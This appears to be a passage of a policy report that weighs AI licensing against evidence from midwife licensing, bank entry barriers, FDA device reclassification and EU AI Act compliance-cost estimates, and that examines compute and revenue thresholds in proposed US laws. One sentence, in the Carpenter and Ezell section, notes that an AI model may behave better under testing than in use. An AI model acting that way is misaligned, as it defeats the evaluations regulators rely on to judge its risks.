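Governments have licensed midwives, banks and medical devices for generations, so real licensing laws can supply some of the evidence that simulated races lack. Sometimes a rule changed for one state, town or product but not for a similar one, which lets economists compare the two. These industries differ from AI in many ways, but they can still show whether a standard makes a dangerous service safer, whether firms become more careful when new competitors are less of a threat, and how much a demanding approval process deters entry.

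### Midwives and maternal deaths

In 1900 most American women gave birth at home with a single doctor or midwife in charge, so a mother's survival depended heavily on that person's work. In most states anyone could practise midwifery. *Occupational Licensing and Maternal Health* (Anderson, Brown and colleagues, 2020) covers deaths by state and year from 1900 to 1940, when 22 states began licensing midwives. It has figures from before and after the law for 18 of them.

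Licensing midwives reduced maternal deaths by 7% to 8%, from an average of about 650 per 100,000 births. Midwives attended roughly 40% of births before the First World War. If they kept that share and the whole reduction was among their patients, deaths among those patients fell by about 18%.

Other improvements in hygiene probably do not explain the drop in maternal deaths, because deaths from tetanus and from bacterial infections unrelated to childbirth did not fall when licensing began. Maternal deaths had also not been falling unusually fast beforehand. The main remaining weakness is that states chose when to pass their laws. The data also cannot separate the effect of training midwives from the effect of excluding the worst ones. A switch from midwives to doctors probably does not explain the result, because studies from the time found that doctors' patients died at higher rates than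 trained midwives' patients. Doctors often carried infections from other patients and used forceps too readily.

The requirements varied greatly. Mississippi judged applicants on their character, cleanliness and intelligence, and on whether they called a doctor in difficult cases. California required an examination and a diploma from a recognised school. Anderson and colleagues find about a 5% reduction in deaths even where basic instruction from a nurse or health officer was enough. Where the law required a diploma, the estimate is about 13%, but the difference could be due to chance. The effect was stronger in urban areas, where officials enforced the laws more strictly.

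Doctors led the campaign against unlicensed midwives, and some wanted to abolish the occupation. Stigler's theory would predict a law that served doctors, and midwives lacked the political power to resist. But mothers also benefited, which fits Peltzman's later view that a rule can both favour a powerful group and improve safety.

### Banks sheltered from new rivals

The midwifery laws imposed a standard on everyone, but the protection argument also depends on established firms becoming more careful because their position has become more valuable. Keeley (1990) tested this idea in *Deposit Insurance, Risk, and Market Power in Banking*, using American banks, which had begun to fail in large numbers in the 1980s. He argued that growing competition had made bank charters less valuable, so banks had less to lose and took more risk.

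Keeley studied 85 large bank holding companies from 1970 to 1986 and found that falling charter values were associated with greater risk. This correlation could have a common cause. For example, a bank that lends badly will also lose market value, whether or not it faces more competition.

A nineteenth-century capital requirement for founding national banks provides a cleaner test. The minimum was twice as high in towns with more than 6,000 people. When a new census put a town above that threshold, the higher minimum applied only to new banks. *The Effects of Banking Competition on Growth and Financial Stability* (Carlson, Correia and Luck, 2018) compares towns that had just crossed the threshold with towns that had stayed just below it. Existing banks in both groups faced the same rules, so a difference in their behaviour should reflect the threat of new competitors.

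Over the next ten years, the towns above the line gained 0.25 to 0.3 fewer national banks on average, a large difference given that most of these towns had only one or two. Their existing banks increased lending by 13 to 15 percentage points less than banks in the other towns, and held more capital relative to their loans. They were also about 5 percentage points less likely to fail. Lending slowed soon after the census, before many new banks could have opened, and it slowed even in towns where the number of banks never changed. Banks had apparently been lending more because new competitors could enter.

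This is the closest real case to the protection argument, and it supports the argument's doubtful last step. But the banks became safer largely by doing less business. The equivalent for an AI developer might be a slower release schedule or a smaller training run, and neither requires a larger safety team. The higher entry barrier also harmed the towns that faced it, which had lower farm output per person ten years after the census.

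The banks had unusually strong reasons to be careful because there was no deposit insurance and no central bank to rescue them (Liberty Street Economics, *Once Upon a Time in the Banking Sector*, 2019). An AI developer could survive an accident that harmed only outsiders, so a more valuable market position would give it less reason to prevent such an accident than it gave the banks to avoid failure.

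Four other economists have since rerun the analysis in *A Comment on "The Effects of Banking Competition on Growth and Financial Stability"* (Calef, Chzhen and colleagues, 2023). They reproduced the published results, apart from one small discrepancy caused by a coding error. Most findings held up in their checks, but several lost statistical significance when the economists removed the most extreme 1% of values at each end of the data.

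Other studies of banking have had mixed results. Carlson and colleagues cite research on American states that lifted limits on bank branches. Some of these studies found that banks became safer, while others found that they took more risk. Averaged over many studies, competition has had almost no effect on bank stability. The evidence from nineteenth-century towns therefore shows that protection can make firms more careful, but not that it usually does.

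### The wait for a first approval

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews risky medical devices before manufacturers can sell them in the United States. Ariel Stern of Harvard Business School compared the FDA's review times for the first device of a new kind with those for the devices that followed. Smith School of Business' *Counting the Costs, and Opportunities, of Medical Tech Regulation*, which describes 30 years of FDA data, reports that the first manufacturer waited about 34% longer than the second. The extra wait took up 16% to 21% of the time the first manufacturer could expect to be the only seller.

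Small firms were less likely to be pioneers. They may have found the wait harder to finance, or large firms may develop more new kinds of device. Stern found that approval times had little to do with how novel the technology was, but became shorter once the agency published clear guidelines. Much of the delay therefore seems to come from uncertainty about what an application should contain, and a regulator can reduce that uncertainty without lowering its standard.

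At the frontier of AI, a similar delay might hurt incumbents more than entrants. The largest developers usually build the first model with a new capability, so they would have to wait while the authority worked out how to test it. A follower could then use the tests that the incumbents had paid to develop. In downstream products, a start-up may well be first with a new medical or legal tool, so the burden could fall on the entrant, as it seems to have done with devices.

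Europe's rules for medical devices, which also cover medical software, raise similar problems. *Exploring Impediments Imposed by the Medical Device Regulation EU 2017/745 on Software* reports that a lack of regulatory knowledge can keep firms, especially start-ups, out of the market, and that acquiring it adds to their costs. The review *The European Medical Device Ecosystem* says that, until recently, evidence that delay under these rules reduces innovation came mostly from firms' own statements. It describes a 2026 economic model in which a longer assessment uses up more of a device's patent life. In the model, three extra years of protection for the riskiest devices would raise development effort aimed at Europe by about 13%. This figure is calculated from assumed incentives rather than from data on what firms have done.

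### Medical devices moved to lighter approval

Few studies measure entry, innovation and safety after the same change in the law. *Regulating the Innovators* (Rogers, 2025) measures all three for medical devices that the FDA moved from a stricter regulatory class to a lighter one.

The FDA places each medical device in one of three classes. A new high-risk device in Class III generally needs approval based on clinical evidence. A Class II device usually needs clearance, which requires the manufacturer to show that the device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. Most Class I devices need no review before sale, only registration of the facility. In a survey of 204 mostly early-stage firms, FDA requirements cost an average of $75 million for a Class III device and $24 million for a Class II device.

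Rogers studies 12 device types that moved from Class III to Class II, such as daily-wear soft contact lenses, and 56 that moved from Class II to Class I, such as ventilator tubing. He compares these with device types that had similar earlier records, types that treat similar conditions, and types that the FDA moved later. He leaves out moves from Class III that manufacturers had requested, because a firm might ask for lighter approval just when it has a new product ready.

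The table gives his estimates against the first of these comparison groups. All figures are per device type per year.

| Outcome | Class III to II: before | Class III to II: change | Class II to I: before | Class II to I: change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patents filed | 8.3 | +11.6 | 16.5 | +10.4 (not significant) |
| New firms filing patents | 3.9 | +6.4 | 7.5 | +5.4 |
| Devices submitted to the FDA | 0.95 | +3.0 | No comparable data | No comparable data |
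| Firms new to the FDA | 0.07 | +0.42 | No comparable data | No comparable data |
| Firms already making other devices | 0.28 | +1.38 | No comparable data | No comparable data |
| Reported hospitalisations | 0.25 | +2.97 | 0.14 | −1.77 |
| Reported deaths | 0.08 | +0.89 (weak evidence) | 0.21 | −0.43 (weak evidence) |

After the move from Class III to Class II, entry by firms new to the FDA rose sixfold or more. Such a firm entered the market for a given type of device about once every 14 years before the change and about once every two years after it. These newcomers appear to have been mostly independent, since only one of the 20 new spinal implant makers that Rogers checked was a subsidiary. But about three-quarters of all the additional entrants were established companies that already sold other devices.

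Device submissions rose by about 850% among the firms with the least experience of FDA procedures and by about 50% among those with the most. Among listed companies, the smallest also increased their patenting the most. These differences support the claim that approval costs burden newcomers more than established firms. The new patents received two to three times as many citations as earlier ones, so firms were not just filing more trivial patents.

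When medical devices moved from Class II to Class I, the price of outpatient procedures that used them fell by about 27%. The estimate drops to 13% if human experts, instead of a language model, match the devices to the procedures. The move from Class III to Class II brought in many more firms but had no clear effect on prices.

The effect of that move on safety is uncertain. Rogers concludes that severe adverse events did not increase, but reported hospitalisations rose by about three a year for each device type. The rise is statistically significant relative to the first comparison group, and similar in size but less certain relative to the other two. The number of devices submitted had roughly quadrupled, so the rise may reflect more patients using them rather than a higher risk to each patient. Rogers could match only three of the 12 device types to procedures in the insurance data, too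 few to adjust for use.

This gap matters for AI because, of the three regimes, Class III approval most resembles a frontier licence that requires extensive tests before release. The study shows that relaxing Class III approval brought in many new firms and ideas, but it cannot establish whether this also caused more patient injuries.

The FDA also chose to move devices for which it thought lighter rules would be enough. In *Comments on "Regulating the Innovators"*, the Brookings economist Matthew Fiedler doubts that the results would extend to other Class III devices, which have very different profiles. For the same reason, the results provide little evidence about removing the approval requirement for a technology whose risks the regulator does not yet understand.

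The FDA took about ten years to move daily-wear contact lenses, a well-understood device, into a less strictly regulated class, partly because the necessary safety data were in manufacturers' confidential applications. An AI authority that kept developers' test results secret could face the same problem when it wanted to relax its requirements.

### Whether liability can take the place of approval

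Safety seems to have improved after devices moved from Class II to Class I, which ended review before sale. Rogers estimates that the move reduced hospitalisations by 61% to 71%. He also finds that patents for these devices became more likely to mention safety.

A rate of 0.14 hospitalisations a year cannot fall by 1.77, so the estimate means that reports for the comparison devices rose much more than reports for the devices that changed class. Fiedler points out that the FDA's database began to include manufacturers' reports in 1996, when many of the devices were changing class. If the comparison devices had more unrecorded injuries before then, adding these reports would make the reclassified devices appear to have become safer.

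Rogers accepts that the wider database probably exaggerates the immediate fall, but reports from sources other than manufacturers fell too. The improvement also remained for the 15 device types where he could divide injuries by the number of procedures. Product recalls fell by about half, although the difference appeared only around seven years after the change. Together, these checks make a large increase in injuries unlikely and some improvement plausible.

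He attributes the improvement to firms becoming easier to sue. In the 1990s, the maker of a Class II device could often defeat a claim by showing that the FDA had cleared the device. The maker of a Class I device had no such clearance to cite, so it had to expect more lawsuits and had a stronger reason to prevent injuries. The improvement was greatest among large companies, which could not escape a big judgment through bankruptcy as easily as small ones.

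In 2015, the FDA removed the clearance requirement for more than 200 types of Class II device. The makers of most of these devices had already lost their protection from lawsuits, so their liability hardly changed. Rogers finds no significant change in injuries or recalls, which suggests that liability, rather than the end of clearance by itself, had improved safety in the 1990s.

Given the timing of the first change, some of the improvement might have happened without any move to Class I. In 1996 the Supreme Court's decision in *Medtronic v. Lohr* weakened the protection from lawsuits for Class II devices generally, so devices that stayed in Class II also became easier to sue.

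These results suggest that an AI licence should not protect its holder from liability. A developer that could use its licence as a defence against every claim would have less reason to look for faults that the authority had missed. The Blumenthal–Hawley framework avoids this problem by combining licensing with a right to sue.

Replacing the licence with liability is harder to justify, especially for frontier training. Liability depends on tracing harm to its source, which a hospital can usually do when a device breaks inside a patient, but the victim of a cyberattack may never learn which model helped the attacker. The damage from a catastrophe could also exceed the developer's assets. Liability is more promising for downstream products that cause traceable harm, such as a diagnostic tool that misses tumours.

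Many downstream firms are small, however, and could go bankrupt instead of paying. Rogers suggests requiring small manufacturers to carry liability insurance. This would probably cost a careful start-up less than a long approval process, but it would also be a barrier to entry if insurers had no record to help them price an unfamiliar AI product and charged heavily for the uncertainty.

The age of a technology also affects how safely a regulator can relax approval. Rogers found that, on average, the share of adverse events that were serious rose after reclassification for newer types of device and fell for older ones. The dividing line was about 30 years for moves from Class III to Class II and 63 years for moves from Class II to Class I. These ages are rough estimates because they come from straight lines fitted to scattered results. General-purpose AI models have been on sale for only a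 few years, so they would count as young even if the estimates were far off.

### How closely AI resembles a drug or a device

In *An FDA for AI?*, Carpenter and Ezell (2024) ask whether the conditions that make approval work in medicine also exist for frontier AI. They define approval regulation as a system in which a firm must test its product and a regulator uses the results to decide whether the firm may go ahead. Firms have a reason to run the tests properly because the regulator can refuse approval.

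Drug companies have another reason to behave well. They earn most from their newest products, so even a profitable company depends on the regulator's next decision, and a good reputation can make approval faster and more likely. Frontier AI developers also depend on regularly releasing new models, which strengthens the case for licensing each one.

The table summarises the conditions that Carpenter and Ezell discuss. Its last column extends the comparison to a single-purpose downstream product, such as software that reads X-rays.

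| Condition | Drugs and devices | Frontier models | Single-purpose AI products |
|---|---|---|---|
| The product stays the same after approval | Mostly | No, because others can modify it | Partly, since the underlying model may change |
| Testers know which harms to look for | Usually | Only for some harms | Often |
| Outsiders can see that tests took place | Usually | Often not | Depends on the customer |
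| The regulator can find the developers | Yes | Probably, because training needs large data centres | Harder, because there are many small firms |
| Serious harm can occur before sale | Mainly to people in trials | Yes, through theft or misuse | Less likely |

A drug trial gives many patients the same molecule, and doctors check for familiar side effects such as liver damage. With enough patients, they can estimate how often each one occurs. Frontier developers have no comparable record for a catastrophe that has never happened. They can ask experts to try to make a model misbehave, but Carpenter and Ezell note that such tests are more likely to find dangers that people have already imagined. Financial stress tests before 2008 had the same weakness, because they did not include a severe enough fall in house prices. An AI model may also behave better in a test than it does in use.

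Customers can also change a model after its approval by training it further or connecting it to new tools. If each change needed new approval, the authority would have to make far more decisions than the FDA makes for a drug. If no change needed approval, a firm could get a harmless version approved and then add dangerous capabilities.

AI differs most clearly from medicine in that it can cause harm before release. A failed drug that is never released poses little danger to the public, but an unreleased AI model could do serious harm if stolen. Carpenter and Ezell, like Anderljung and colleagues, therefore ask whether large training runs should also need approval. This concern gives little reason to license the development of ordinary downstream products.

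Enforcement is difficult even in medicine. Companies whose drugs the FDA approved in 2008 had promised 85 further studies, and five years later they had completed only 26. Carpenter and Ezell also point to banking, where American agencies employ more than 60,000 examiners and collect detailed figures from each bank every quarter. AI regulators have nothing like this access. But frontier training needs so much computing power that it is hard to hide from the companies that supply the computers.

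Carpenter and Ezell suspect, as Altman does, that a regulator can oversee an industry more easily if it has few firms. This would favour approval at the frontier, where there are few developers, but the evidence that approval can measure risk is better for single-purpose products, which many developers make.

The FDA developed its methods slowly. A 1906 law let the government remove harmful medicines from sale, but the government began reviewing new drugs before sale only in the 1930s and began requiring proof that they worked in 1962. Carpenter and Ezell conclude that the conditions for approving frontier AI may not exist yet, and that regulators could learn from registration, reporting and better tests. They acknowledge that waiting is risky because a catastrophe might happen before regulators have learned enough.

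### When licensing raised quality and when it only reduced entry

Licensing has the best record where it introduced a basic standard into an unregulated market. Midwives, for example, could prevent many deaths by keeping clean, avoiding unnecessary intervention and calling a doctor in time. The authorities knew what to require, and even the simplest licences seem to have helped.

Stricter rules for occupations that already needed a licence have achieved less. Anderson and colleagues describe a study by Kleiner and Kudrle of recruits to the US Air Force. Recruits who grew up in states with the strictest rules for dentists had no better teeth than the others, although there was evidence that the rules raised the price of basic dental care. Other researchers found that forbidding nurse practitioners to prescribe controlled medicines had no effect on infant deaths but made routine visits for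 healthy children more expensive. However, small benefits from one rule are hard to detect because many specialists contribute to each patient's health in modern medicine.

Some rules both reduce entry and raise quality. Hotz and Xiao found that American childcare regulations reduced the number of centres but improved care in those that remained. Whether such a rule is worthwhile depends partly on what happens to families who lose a place, since some may turn to uninspected care.

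A licence can even increase supply if it makes a service lawful or more acceptable to customers. Kiser studied American births from 1989 to 2021 and found that home births rose by 20% to 30% when states began to license midwives who were not nurses. Kiser found little evidence that licensing affected the health of mothers or babies. An AI licence might similarly help a start-up whose customers would otherwise trust only a famous company, if the start-up could afford to apply.

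In 2015, the FDA dropped its clearance requirement for more than 200 types of medical device. The number of new firms filing patents for these devices nearly doubled within two years, and Rogers found no loss of safety. This is the clearest case of a requirement that mainly kept firms out. The hazards were familiar, manufacturers were already liable for injuries, and the FDA had judged the devices safe enough to exempt.

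Frontier training resembles midwifery in 1900 in that a licence would introduce rules where few exist. As in midwifery, some precautions are already known, such as protecting a model from theft, and an authority could require them now. A general requirement that developers prove a model safe would work less well, because nobody yet has tests that could prove it. A company that makes software for reading X-rays is more like the device makers. An authority could measure how often its software misses a tumour, but an expensive approval process would discourage inexperienced firms and become harder to justify as hospitals learned how such software fails.

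## What a licence costs in frontier training and in other AI work

A licence deters a newcomer only if it costs a lot compared with the newcomer's other expenses. Suppose a licence costs $20 million a year in tests, staff and fees, whatever the applicant's size. The table compares that licence with a much cheaper one.

| Developer's annual budget | Licence costing $1.5 million a year | Licence costing $20 million a year |
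|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 15% | 200% |
| $100 million | 1.5% | 20% |
| $1 billion | 0.15% | 2% |
| $10 billion | 0.015% | 0.2% |

The more expensive licence would hardly change a frontier developer's plans, but a start-up with $10 million could not afford it, so it matters a great deal whether the start-up needs one.

### Estimates for frontier models

The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) estimated what the European Parliament's draft of the AI Act, the strictest version, would have cost developers of general-purpose models. The draft would have required them to test each model, involve outside experts, write technical documentation and run a quality management system, a set of procedures for checking their own work. The estimate assumes five extra employees working for three months on the smallest model and just over five months on the largest. It adds €100,000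 to €410,000 for outside evaluation and €360,000 for the documentation and quality management system.

| Training computation (FLOP) | Investment in the model | Compliance cost | Share of investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | €61 million | €0.8 million | 1.34% |
| 10^25 | €234 million | €1.0 million | 0.42% |
| 2.1 × 10^25 (GPT-4) | €457 million | €1.0 million | 0.22% |
| 10^26 | €2.0 billion | €1.4 million | 0.07% |

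The shares are small partly because the investment figure includes the full price of the chips, which a developer can reuse for its next model, and €41 million in salaries for every model, however small. By the same method, a lean company that trained the smallest of these models with €5 million in salaries would spend about 3.4% on compliance. The share would probably be higher if the company rented its chips for a few months instead of buying them. The five employees are also in addition to the testing teams that large developers already have, and a newcomer may have no such team.

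Even if compliance cost ten times as much as The Future Society estimated, it would equal only 0.7% of the largest investment, compared with 13% of the smallest. Frontier training has also become more expensive since 2023. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) puts the cost of frontier systems at hundreds of millions or billions of dollars, and WIRED reports that a competitive frontier model requires billions in capital. A newcomer that can raise that much can also pay for tests and paperwork, but it might not be able to meet a more demanding condition, such as security strong enough to keep out a foreign intelligence service.

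### The cost of waiting

These estimates leave out delay, which may cost more than the fees. A developer might put $1 billion into a model and then have to wait three months for approval. If its customers simply buy three months later, the delay costs about $25 million in interest at 10% a year, more than the $20 million licence. If a better model will replace this one on a fixed date, the developer permanently loses three months of sales, which is $300 million in profit if the model earns $100 million a month. The loss is smaller when every developer has to wait equally long, because the better model is delayed too.

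A three-month wait costs the start-up with a $10 million budget about $2.5 million in salaries and rent. This is no larger a share of its budget than a large developer pays to keep its staff for three months, so delay burdens the two more evenly than a fixed fee does. The start-up's difficulty is cash, because it has no older model to sell while it waits. If investors have given it enough money for 18 months, the wait uses up a sixth of it. A firm deadline for the authority's decision could therefore be worth more to the start-up than a discount on the fee.

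### Where the EU's 17% and €400,000 come from

Two far higher figures circulate about the EU Act: that it adds 17% to the cost of developing an AI system, and that compliance can cost a company €400,000. Neither figure describes a frontier model or the price of a licence.

The 17% comes from the European Commission's *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence*, which the Brussels think tank CEPS and two partners carried out in late 2020. They assumed an average AI system worth €170,000 and listed the work needed to meet five requirements covering training data, record-keeping, information for users, human oversight, and accuracy and robustness. That work came to about 343 hours a year at €32 an hour, or €10,977. They added €12,800 for a fifth of an employee's time, €5,000 for security tests and €500 for data. The total, €29,277, is 17% of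 €170,000.

The percentage therefore compares a yearly cost with the value of a system, assuming the company did none of this work before. When the study allowed for existing practice, the cost fell to €18,629, or 11%. That correction is also a guess, because the study ranked industries by how much data they use and assumed that the best-prepared one already does half of what the law would require.

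The €400,000 figure first appeared in Benjamin Mueller's *AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years*, a 2021 report from the Center for Data Innovation, part of the American think tank ITIF. Mueller gave it as the most that a typical small or mid-sized company would pay if it deployed a "high-risk" AI system, the Act's term for uses such as marking exams or screening job applicants. CEPS's *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021) objected that Mueller had probably added two of CEPS's own figures: €330,000, the top of its range for setting up a quality management system from scratch, and €71,400 for a year's upkeep. A company sets up such a system once and can use it for all its products. The requirement also applies only to companies that provide high-risk systems, not to those that deploy them.

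The €31 billion in Mueller's title seems to be 17% of the total AI investment of €182 billion that the study's high-growth scenario projected for the EU from 2021 to 2025. CEPS had assumed that only a tenth of AI systems would be high-risk, which would reduce the figure to about €3 billion.

A draft of the European Commission's *Impact assessment/Proposal for a Regulation laying down requirements for Artificial Intelligence* put the initial cost of compliance at only €6,000 to €7,000 per application, plus €3,000 to €7,500 for verification. Together these come to between 5% and 9% of the price of a €170,000 system. According to ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is 'High Risk'* (2021), Commission staff left quality management systems out of their costing because they thought most companies making AI systems already had them. That is plausible for a manufacturer of medical scanners but much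 less so for a new software company, so the costing omits the expense most likely to deter an entrant.

Researchers still repeat the higher figures without the assumptions behind them. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) presents the 17% as an addition to development costs, and *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (Marino and Lane, 2026) cites both figures.

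Bonefeld-Dahl (2026), director general of the trade association DIGITALEUROPE, gives a newer estimate in *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators*. A company with 50 workers would pay €320,000 to €600,000 at first and up to €150,000 a year afterwards. A trade association has reason to choose a high figure, but this one is not absurd for a company that starts with nothing. The upper figures from CEPS for a quality system, a year's upkeep and one product add up to about €430,000, or €8,600 per worker.

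An application company can therefore spend about ten times as large a share of its budget on complying with ordinary product rules as The Future Society estimated for even the smallest general-purpose model it considered. The ratio is rough because the two percentages have different denominators, but the gap is wide, and a licence on top of those rules would widen it further.

### Whom existing and proposed rules cover

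Legislators writing rules for general-purpose models have mostly tried to spare small companies by setting thresholds. The EU Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, sets its threshold at 10^26 FLOP and keeps its main duties for companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Lori Trahan's office describes New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as closely related laws.

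Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), H.R. 9925, in the U.S. House of Representatives in July 2026. The bill would replace the matching parts of those state laws. It had not yet had a hearing by mid-September, as Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*. A month before the bill was introduced, Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed its own thresholds.

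| Rule | Training computation | Size of company | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, systemic-risk models | More than 10^25 | Any | Test the model, reduce its risks, secure it, report serious incidents |
| California's SB 53 | More than 10^26 | More than $500 million revenue a year | Publish and follow a safety framework |
| Anthropic's proposal | More than 10^25 | More than $500 million AI revenue, or more than $1 billion spent on AI research and development | Test, publish results, submit to independent evaluation, keep the model secure |
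| FRONTIER Act, frontier developer | More than 10^26 | Any | Publish a report on each new model, report serious incidents |
| FRONTIER Act, large developer | More than 10^26 | More than $50 million revenue and at least $1 billion AI spending over three years | Also publish a safety framework, have a yearly audit, register |
| FRONTIER Act, very large developer | More than 10^26 | More than $5 billion revenue and at least $10 billion AI spending over three years | Also hire a licensed assessor |

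None of these rules requires developers to get a licence. Anthropic's proposal comes closest, because it would let the government block the deployment of a dangerous model. Under the FRONTIER Act, a large developer must file a statement and pay a fee before working on a frontier model. The Department of Commerce cannot refuse the statement, so this is registration rather than licensing. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend work on a model only by emergency order, after finding an imminent catastrophic risk.

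Few companies meet any of these tests. In late 2023 The Future Society counted six that had trained a model above 10^24 FLOP and two above 10^25, one of them unconfirmed. Ball and Ramakrishnan put the number of American frontier developers at five to ten in 2025. A cosponsor of the FRONTIER Act refers to a "handful of companies" in Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*. The bill would have Commerce publish a list of registered large developers, which would give an exact count.

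It is less clear whether a start-up could be among them. WIRED quotes an Anthropic official who finds it hard to imagine a start-up reaching the company's $500 million threshold, though WIRED thinks a handful of promising ones could. Anthropic's earlier *The Need for Transparency in Frontier AI* suggested a much lower threshold of about $100 million in annual revenue. A model doesn't become more dangerous when its developer's revenue crosses either threshold, so the choice of threshold mostly reflects how many companies a legislator wants to burden.

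### Too few licensed assessors

The only licence in the FRONTIER Act is for assessors. An organisation needs one from Commerce to assess a very large developer, and must show that it is independent of the AI industry and that its methods are adequate. It then reports at least every six months on whether the developer keeps catastrophic risk low enough for the model's benefits to outweigh it. Commerce must revoke the licence if models that the assessor verified fall short, unless the assessor had recommended adequate corrections and the developer ignored them. The threat of revocation works much like the vigilant incentive that Bova and colleagues modelled, in which assessors lose their payment if they miss unsafe behaviour.

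There may be few qualified assessors. An opinion piece, Amuse on X's *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, describes a hypothetical bridge inspection system in which only three firms qualify and each appointment takes nine months, so the shortage has the effect of a ban. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns for independent verification, expects licensed assessors to compete and improve their methods. Neither source estimates how many assessors there would be.

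Under the bill as written, a shortage of assessors is unlikely to amount to a ban. A very large developer may release a model without waiting for its assessor's opinion. The duty to hire an assessor begins a year after Commerce licenses the first one with room for a client, so developers have no duty to hire if no assessor qualifies. A shortage could cause trouble if only one or two qualify, because the deadline would then apply to every very large developer, and any that could not find an assessor would risk a penalty of up to $1 million a day. Five such developers would need at least ten reports a year, plus any extra assessments Commerce ordered.

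Those five could afford to outbid anyone for scarce experts, so the shortage might hurt the next tier of developers more. A large developer needs a yearly audit from an outside firm that has worked with specialists in frontier-model safety. The auditor does not need a licence, but it would recruit from the same small group of people.

An earlier draft, from June 2026, would have required licensed assessors for all large developers, according to a summary by Lori Trahan's office. Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports that the draft's threshold was $500 million in revenue. The July bill limits the requirement to the top tier and directs the Government Accountability Office to report every year on the assessors' number, capacity and barriers to entry. It also shields assessors from nearly all lawsuits over catastrophes, which should attract more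 of them but removes one reason for them to be careful.

A shortage of assessors would be far more damaging if developers needed an assessor's approval before every release. Developers would have to wait for approval, and assessors might well serve their largest and most regular clients first.

### Five kinds of work outside frontier training

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further, for example on a law firm's contracts. It usually takes a tiny fraction of the original computation, so a threshold that counted only the new training would not cover it. The FRONTIER Act, however, adds the computation used in later modifications to that of the original run. Its wording does not make clear whether a start-up that fine-tunes somebody else's 10^26 model has trained a frontier model. If it has, it must publish a report on the model and disclose serious incidents, though it would be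 too small to need the audits. A training licence with the same wording would be much harsher, because the start-up would need permission before starting even a week of fine-tuning.

Companies that build applications on a finished model fall outside the compute thresholds. Their costs come from rules on particular uses, such as the EU's requirements for high-risk systems. Ball and Ramakrishnan think such rules can be as onerous as rules on models, and often more so, because they also discourage customers from adopting AI. A $20 million licence for diagnostic software would shut most start-ups out of that market. The licence might still be justified for a product that could kill patients, but a threshold for frontier training would not reduce the burden on start-ups.

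Few universities could pay for a training run of 10^25 FLOP, which The Future Society priced at €234 million. The EU Act also exempts models developed solely for scientific research, and the FRONTIER Act does not count sharing a model mainly for evaluation as deployment. Academics are more likely to suffer indirectly, because outside researchers would have less to study if a licence led developers to keep their models' parameters secret.

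The developer of an open-weight model faces the same testing costs as any other developer but may earn little from a model that it gives away. It also could not meet a licence condition that required it to recall downloaded copies or monitor how people use them. The EU Act relaxes some duties for open-source models, though not for those with systemic risk. Under the FRONTIER Act, releasing the weights of a frontier model can count as a substantial modification, which requires a new public report with the results of any risk assessments.

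A company can also train a small model on a larger one's outputs, which is called distillation. It might use 10^24 FLOP, a hundredth of the American thresholds, to imitate a model that took 10^26. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether the computation that produces such training data should count. If it does not, a capable imitation falls outside the rule. Counting it could put a small company over the threshold because of computation done in someone else's data centre, and the company might have no way of knowing how much was used.

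### Whether thresholds keep the market open

A high threshold means that a company needs no approval until it is already rich. Few growing companies would stop just short of it to avoid compliance costs, because those costs would be a small share of their spending. A developer at the bottom of the FRONTIER Act's large tier has spent $1 billion on AI in three years, or about $333 million a year. Even a $20 million compliance bill would be only 6% of that, and at the bottom of the very large tier it would be 0.6%. If the threshold were $30 million a year, companies would have more reason to stay below it, since the same bill would take two-thirds of the budget.

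The change could still be abrupt, because once the law is fully in effect, a company that enters the large tier has 90 days to publish a safety framework, hire an auditor and register. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that the state bills that became law were modest and mirrored industry practice. Established developers therefore already do much of what these laws require, while a company entering the tier for the first time has to put those practices in place.

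Companies might also reorganize to stay outside a rule. Yew and colleagues list ways to obey the letter of the EU AI Act while defeating its purpose. A firm could put a person between an AI system and its decisions so that the system arguably isn't autonomous, or present a commercial project as research. When the EU began to regulate genetically modified crops, seed producers used radiation and chemicals to create similar plants that the rules did not cover. Yew and colleagues found little documented avoidance of the AI Act, which was still new, so most of their list is prediction.

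Splitting a company in two is an obvious way to stay under the threshold, and the FRONTIER Act counters it by counting affiliates' revenue and spending together. But its definition of an affiliate mentions only control "through an intermediary". Read literally, that could leave out a subsidiary that the parent owns directly. This is probably a drafting slip, but a developer near the threshold would have its lawyers look for such gaps.

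As computation gets cheaper, a fixed compute threshold reaches smaller companies. To prevent this, California legislators in 2024 amended an earlier bill, SB 1047, to cover only models whose training computation cost at least $100 million. Better methods also let developers reach a given capability with less computation, so more dangerous models can fall below the threshold. The FRONTIER Act allows Commerce to raise its thresholds but not to lower them. Newcomers can therefore rely on Commerce not lowering the thresholds to cover them, but if a much smaller model turned out to be dangerous, only Congress could extend the ordinary duties to its developer.

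Computation used after training weakens the measure further. OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, improved on earlier models partly by using more computation to answer each question. Ball and Ramakrishnan judge that the smaller o1-mini was almost certainly below SB 1047's threshold of 10^26 operations, yet it outperformed many frontier models at coding and mathematics. The training total is also open to argument, because a regulator has to decide whether to count failed runs and how to treat a model that keeps learning while customers use it. Whatever the regulator decides, developers can exploit the rule and inspectors have more to check.

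Open-weight models now trail the best closed ones by only months. An entrant can start from a free model that is nearly as good as the leaders', which helps it more than any exemption would. But this also gives licensed developers less reason to behave well, because they have only a few months of rent to protect. An authority could restore some of that rent by lowering the threshold to cover open-weight models too, but this would bring back the barrier to entry that the threshold was supposed to remove.

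### Regulating large companies instead of models

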